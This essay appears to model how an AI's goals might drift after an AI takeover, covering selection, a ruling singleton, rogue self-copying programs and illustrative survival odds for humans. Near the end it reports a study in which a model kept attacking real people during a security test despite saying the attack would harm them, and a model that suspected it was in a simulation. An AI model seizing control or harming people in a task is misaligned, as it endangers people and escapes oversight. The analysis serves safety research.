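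Selection might favour a few highly intelligent AIs, a very large number of simple ones, or both. One commenter doubted that it always favours intelligence. Ants have been very successful without much of it, and if tiny programs can copy themselves using almost no resources, selection might favour vast numbers of simple, fast-changing ones. Someone replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. But bacteria and pests have survived many attempts to get rid of them.

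This argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns the goals an intelligent mind could have, not which goals would become common under competition. But if the argument is right, we can learn even less about where drift would lead by counting possible goals, because most of them would be poor at surviving. According to the essay, the goals that survived might still be entirely indifferent to people. An AI that wanted only to become more intelligent would have as much reason to use the Earth's atoms as the crystal-grower.

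It lists results that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training goals even as their understanding of the world changes greatly, or narrow goals that regularly beat the pursuit of intelligence in complex environments. The objection it considers central is that an AI with a foolish goal might need to win only once. If that AI quickly gained control and prevented all competition, selection might never remove it.

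### A ruler that stops the competition

A single coordinated AI could suppress selection by removing any one of Lewontin's conditions. It could run only identical copies of itself, or allow variation but give every lineage the same number of new machines. With equal allocation, the covariance in the Price equation would be zero however much the AIs' goals differed. The measures a ruling AI might use to preserve its own goal would also suppress much of this selection.

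The task would be harder if some AIs copied themselves in secret. Suppose a rogue program starts with one machine in a trillion. If it grows only 1 per cent faster per generation than everything else, it takes about 2,800 generations to match the rest of the population, so the ruler has plenty of time to find it. But if the ruler holds the rest of the population constant while the rogue program doubles every generation, the program catches up in only about 40 generations.

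Selection would also favour the rogues that were best at hiding. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that, after centuries of effort, humans have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. A ruling AI would have an advantage that doctors lack, since it could design every machine to refuse unauthorised copies. It would have to get that design right before it sent colonies to other galaxies, because a correction could take millions of years to arrive.

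*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that even a sole ruler would remain under pressure to become more intelligent, because it would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't yet imagine. That seems likely, but a ruler can become more intelligent without changing what it wants, so the crystal-grower could solve these problems well and still want to grow crystals.

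An end to selection is good for humans only if the ruling AI's goal is already one they could live with. In that case, people on Earth would no longer have to fear that a faster-growing rival would replace their protector. If the ruling AI's goal were hostile, people might do better with several competing AIs, since at least one might find a reason to shelter humans.

### When spreading would also be good for people

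Selection pushes drift toward whatever spreads best in the circumstances. This is compatible with human welfare only if AIs that look after people leave at least as many successors as AIs that don't, which would most clearly happen if living people were useful to them. Boudry observes that parasites almost never kill off their host populations, and that viruses often become milder over time, but both need their hosts. AIs that could run their own mines and factories would not need us, so a better comparison may be the many species that people destroyed while clearing land for farms.

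Selection would also favour protecting people if AIs and humans could reproduce only together. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses evolutionary changes that create new units of selection. Your body is one such unit, made up of cells. A liver cell's genes reach the next generation only if the whole body reproduces, so the cell gains nothing in the long run by harming the heart. If AIs could make new machines only with the help of living people, they would likewise gain by keeping people healthy. But an AI that escaped this dependence would grow faster than the rest, so the arrangement would last only if escape were very difficult.

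AIs might also enforce a rule against harming people. Suppose an AI loses 1 per cent of its growth by sparing humans, and other AIs take away 5 per cent of the growth of any AI they catch harming humans. If they catch 30 per cent of offenders, the average penalty is 1.5 per cent, so AIs that spare humans grow faster. If they catch only 10 per cent, the average penalty falls to 0.5 per cent, so those that harm humans do. Some AIs would need a reason to enforce the rule. They might care about people, or want a general rule that protects the weak because they could one day be weak themselves.

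If none of these conditions held, people could still survive because sparing them would take almost no resources. Selection would then barely act on an AI's concern for humans, and whatever had produced that concern, such as human text, could keep it common. The share of caring AIs in the galaxy would also matter less than who controlled the Earth. A caring lineage with 5 per cent of the stars could keep everyone alive if it held our solar system and could defend it, but one with 95 per cent could be too far away to help.

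## Combining the forces into a judgement

Suppose the crystal-grower learned from human text, later decided that its remaining fondness for people was a glitch, and now shares the solar system with two rival AIs. Human text, reflection and selection have all acted on its goals, perhaps in different directions. To judge where those goals will end up, we need to know how strong the forces are and in what order they act, because one force can undo the effects of another.

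### How the forces interact

Human text usually acts soonest, while AIs still train on it and are bad at passing on their own goals.

Reflection can remove dispositions that came from human text, as when the novelty-loving AI deletes its concern for people. It can also make lasting changes quickly. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes preferences that include a wish to preserve them, such as wanting to obey a particular religious teacher and wanting to keep wanting that. An AI that could edit its own parameters precisely could give itself such a preference in an afternoon, and later arguments might never change it.

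Selection is usually slower, but it can undo the results of reflection. Suppose ten AIs start with equal resources and think carefully about how to use them. Nine decide to spend half their growth on looking after living creatures, so their holdings grow by 50 per cent each period. The tenth reinvests everything and doubles its holdings each period. After eight periods, it has more than the other nine together.

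The nine AIs might also stop looking after living creatures before they fall behind. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that agents who expect to lose a competition may abandon, in advance, the activities that make them less competitive. If the nine could predict the result on the first day, they might stop that day. Selection can therefore change behaviour as soon as AIs can predict its effects.

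A single controller could stop selection. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could ban the fastest-growing kinds of AI, or tax them until AIs that look after people grow just as fast. Bostrom argues that a local power could not do this for long. If an AI that ruled one star system protected AIs that look after people, the system would grow more slowly than its neighbours, and selection between systems would favour the neighbours.

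A singleton doesn't have to be one machine. Bostrom's examples include a stable alliance and even a widely shared moral code, if the code provides for its own enforcement. So a group of AIs could end selection by reflecting and agreeing on such a code, provided they did so before a faster-growing rival overtook them.

Competition might also end without a singleton. Forethought suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to capture, so whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely. Robin Hanson is more doubtful that competition would end at all, arguing in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Competition that late would matter a great deal for the long-term future of the galaxies, but much less for people who had just survived a takeover.

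A sole ruler may also have less reason to reflect. Forethought argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, and that dictators never have to justify their views or listen to opponents. The argument is about human dictators, and an AI could simulate opponents. But nobody could make it do so, and it might keep the goals it had when it took control.

Such a ruler would not need to know at the start how to stay in power forever. Forethought imagines a government that can secure its rule for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 5 per cent, the government's chance of lasting through a hundred stages is less than 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves at each stage, the government has about a 90 per cent chance of never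 failing. An AI that used the same method to preserve its goals could leave the other forces very little time to act.

### A simple mixture

We can combine these judgments in a weighted sum:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

P is the chance that the AI's goals end in the survivable region. Each weight w is the chance that a particular force dominates, meaning it determines which region the goals end in. Each p is the chance that the goals end in the survivable region if that force dominates. The four forces are the undirected walk, human text, reflection (including any influence of moral truth) and selection. Exactly one force dominates in each possible future, so the weights add up to 1.

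The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and you should replace them with your own.

- **Undirected walk, 0:** a random walk through many dimensions almost never finds a small region. If you think survival depends on a single threshold, use a higher figure.
- **Human text, 0.5:** people have written about both kind and murderous characters, and an AI could come to resemble either.
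- **Reflection, 0.2:** an alien mind would judge its goals by its own standards, and moral truth might not exist or might not move it.
- **Selection, 0.1:** competition favours whatever spreads, which rarely includes care for people who are no longer useful.

The figure for selection is above zero partly because AIs can form alliances. Bostrom suggests that if AIs fought over resources, some of the kinder ones might join the winning side. If all members could prove they were permanently committed to the alliance, the kinder ones would remain safe after the war.

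The weighting starts with selection because it can undo the other forces. If there is a 20 per cent chance that competition lasts long enough to decide which goals survive, selection gets a weight of 0.2. If the AIs rewrite their goals through reflection in a quarter of the remaining cases, reflection also gets 0.2. If human text outweighs the undirected walk in two-thirds of the 0.6 that is left, human text gets 0.4 and the undirected walk gets 0.2. These are the weights in the first row of the table.

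| Situation after the takeover | Undirected walk | Human text | Reflection | Selection | Chance of ending in the survivable region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successors still trained on human text | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 26% |
| Goals set by reward and AI-made data | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 11% |
| Many competing lineages | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 14% |

The calculation for the first row is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. Human text accounts for 20 of the 26 percentage points. You might give human text a figure above 0.5 if you expect successors to read many stories about well-behaved AIs. Such stories improved models' choices in experiments by Tice and colleagues.

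In the second row, AIs learn from rewards for growing crystals and from text that earlier AIs wrote. The undirected walk has the largest weight because nobody knows how well goals would survive this process. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that existing proofs of goal preservation apply to idealised agents. Experiments have found changes in alignment over a limited series of updates, but the effects of longer series are unknown. The survey adds that any earlier guarantee must be rechecked when a system revises the process that chooses its successors.

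In the third row, several groups of AIs expand at once and none can stop the others. People do slightly better than in the second row because the undirected walk, which never helps them in this calculation, has a much smaller weight. If a singleton ended the competition early and we divided selection's weight equally among the other three forces, the result would rise from 14 to 23 per cent.

The formula leaves out the possibility that the AI's goals never change. Let q be the chance that the AI prevents its original goal from changing, and p₀ the chance that this goal is in the survivable region. The overall chance is then qp₀ + (1 − q)P. If q is 0.5 and p₀ is 0.1, the 26 per cent in the first row becomes 18 per cent.

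Drift improves people's prospects only if P is greater than p₀. If the original goal had a 10 per cent chance of being survivable, drift would help in all three situations, though hardly at all in the second. At 50 per cent, drift would make things worse in all three. The few million people the crystal-grower has left alone already live under a goal they can survive, so on these numbers drift would worsen their prospects.

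### Which numbers matter most

Changing one of the p figures changes the result in proportion to that force's weight. If we lower the figure for human text from 0.5 to 0.25, the first result falls from 26 to 16 per cent, but the second falls only from 11 to 10 per cent, because human text rarely dominates in the second case.

With many competing lineages, the figure for selection matters most. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 doubles the result from 14 to 28 per cent. If you think sparing people would hardly disadvantage an AI, you could raise this figure or give selection less weight.

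### Why the near-human region needs its own numbers

We can't reuse the same figures for the near-human region, because an AI must do much more than spare people to be in it. Bostrom makes a related distinction. Agents who value things like friendship and art could lose to agents who only work and expand, either by dying out or by keeping their numbers while their share of the world's resources shrinks. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported much better lives.

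Even an AI with fully human values might not reach the near-human region. Forethought argues that the value of futures under human direction probably varies greatly depending on which humans direct them and what they want. A drifting AI could therefore end up with some real person's values and still waste most of the universe, judged by what humans would want on reflection.

Suppose the chance of reaching the near-human region is 0 per cent for the undirected walk, 5 per cent for human text, 5 per cent for reflection and 1 per cent for selection. With the same weights as before, the overall chance is about 3 per cent for successors trained on human text and about 2 per cent in each of the other situations.

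These figures are reduced from the earlier ones by different factors. The figure for human text is a tenth of its earlier value, because a crude fondness for people might be enough to make an AI spare them but not enough to make it create a wonderful future. The figure for reflection is still a quarter of its earlier value, because an AI that came to care about people through reflection might also think carefully about what would be good for them.

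### Common errors

An attractor's stability doesn't show that it is good, since the stable goal might be growing crystals. Success in competition doesn't show this either. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, its success would not make the result good.

He also warns that evolution's path from microbes to people is no reason to trust it. Even if life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, before producing anyone able to think about its history, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of progress. We can judge the goals at an attractor only by asking what an AI that held them would do.

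Another error is to count one force twice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 leading models chose between tasks and then had to do the ones they chose. All 20 had similar preferences. If shared training text explains the similarity, the finding is evidence that human text gives AIs common values, but not further evidence that reasoning leads different minds to the same conclusions. In the first situation, raising the figure for human text from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the result from 26 to 30 per cent. Counting the same finding again by raising the figure for reflection from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the result to 34 per cent.

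The takeover itself can also be counted twice. It is a reason to lower the figures for human text and moral truth, but if you already took it into account when you arrived at 0.5 for human text, you shouldn't lower that figure again.

People also mistake what a model says in conversation for its final goals. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. They replayed the situation in a simulation and gave the model increasing evidence that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. As the evidence increased, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 pieces of this evidence added to its notes.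 When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do real harm.

This gap may come partly from the way developers train models. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests how agents treat animal welfare when they have authority to buy things. It cites Kutasov and colleagues, who found that standard alignment training on chat did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar situations, while training on invented documents improved behaviour both in chat and when models acted as agents. A model might therefore give kind answers because of training that has little effect on its other behaviour.

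Bad actions don't reveal final goals either. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated, so it may have wanted to finish its task rather than hurt anyone. To learn what an AI would do with absolute power, we would need to see how it behaves when it believes nobody can stop it. Such tests are getting harder to run. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it too often suspected it was in a simulation.
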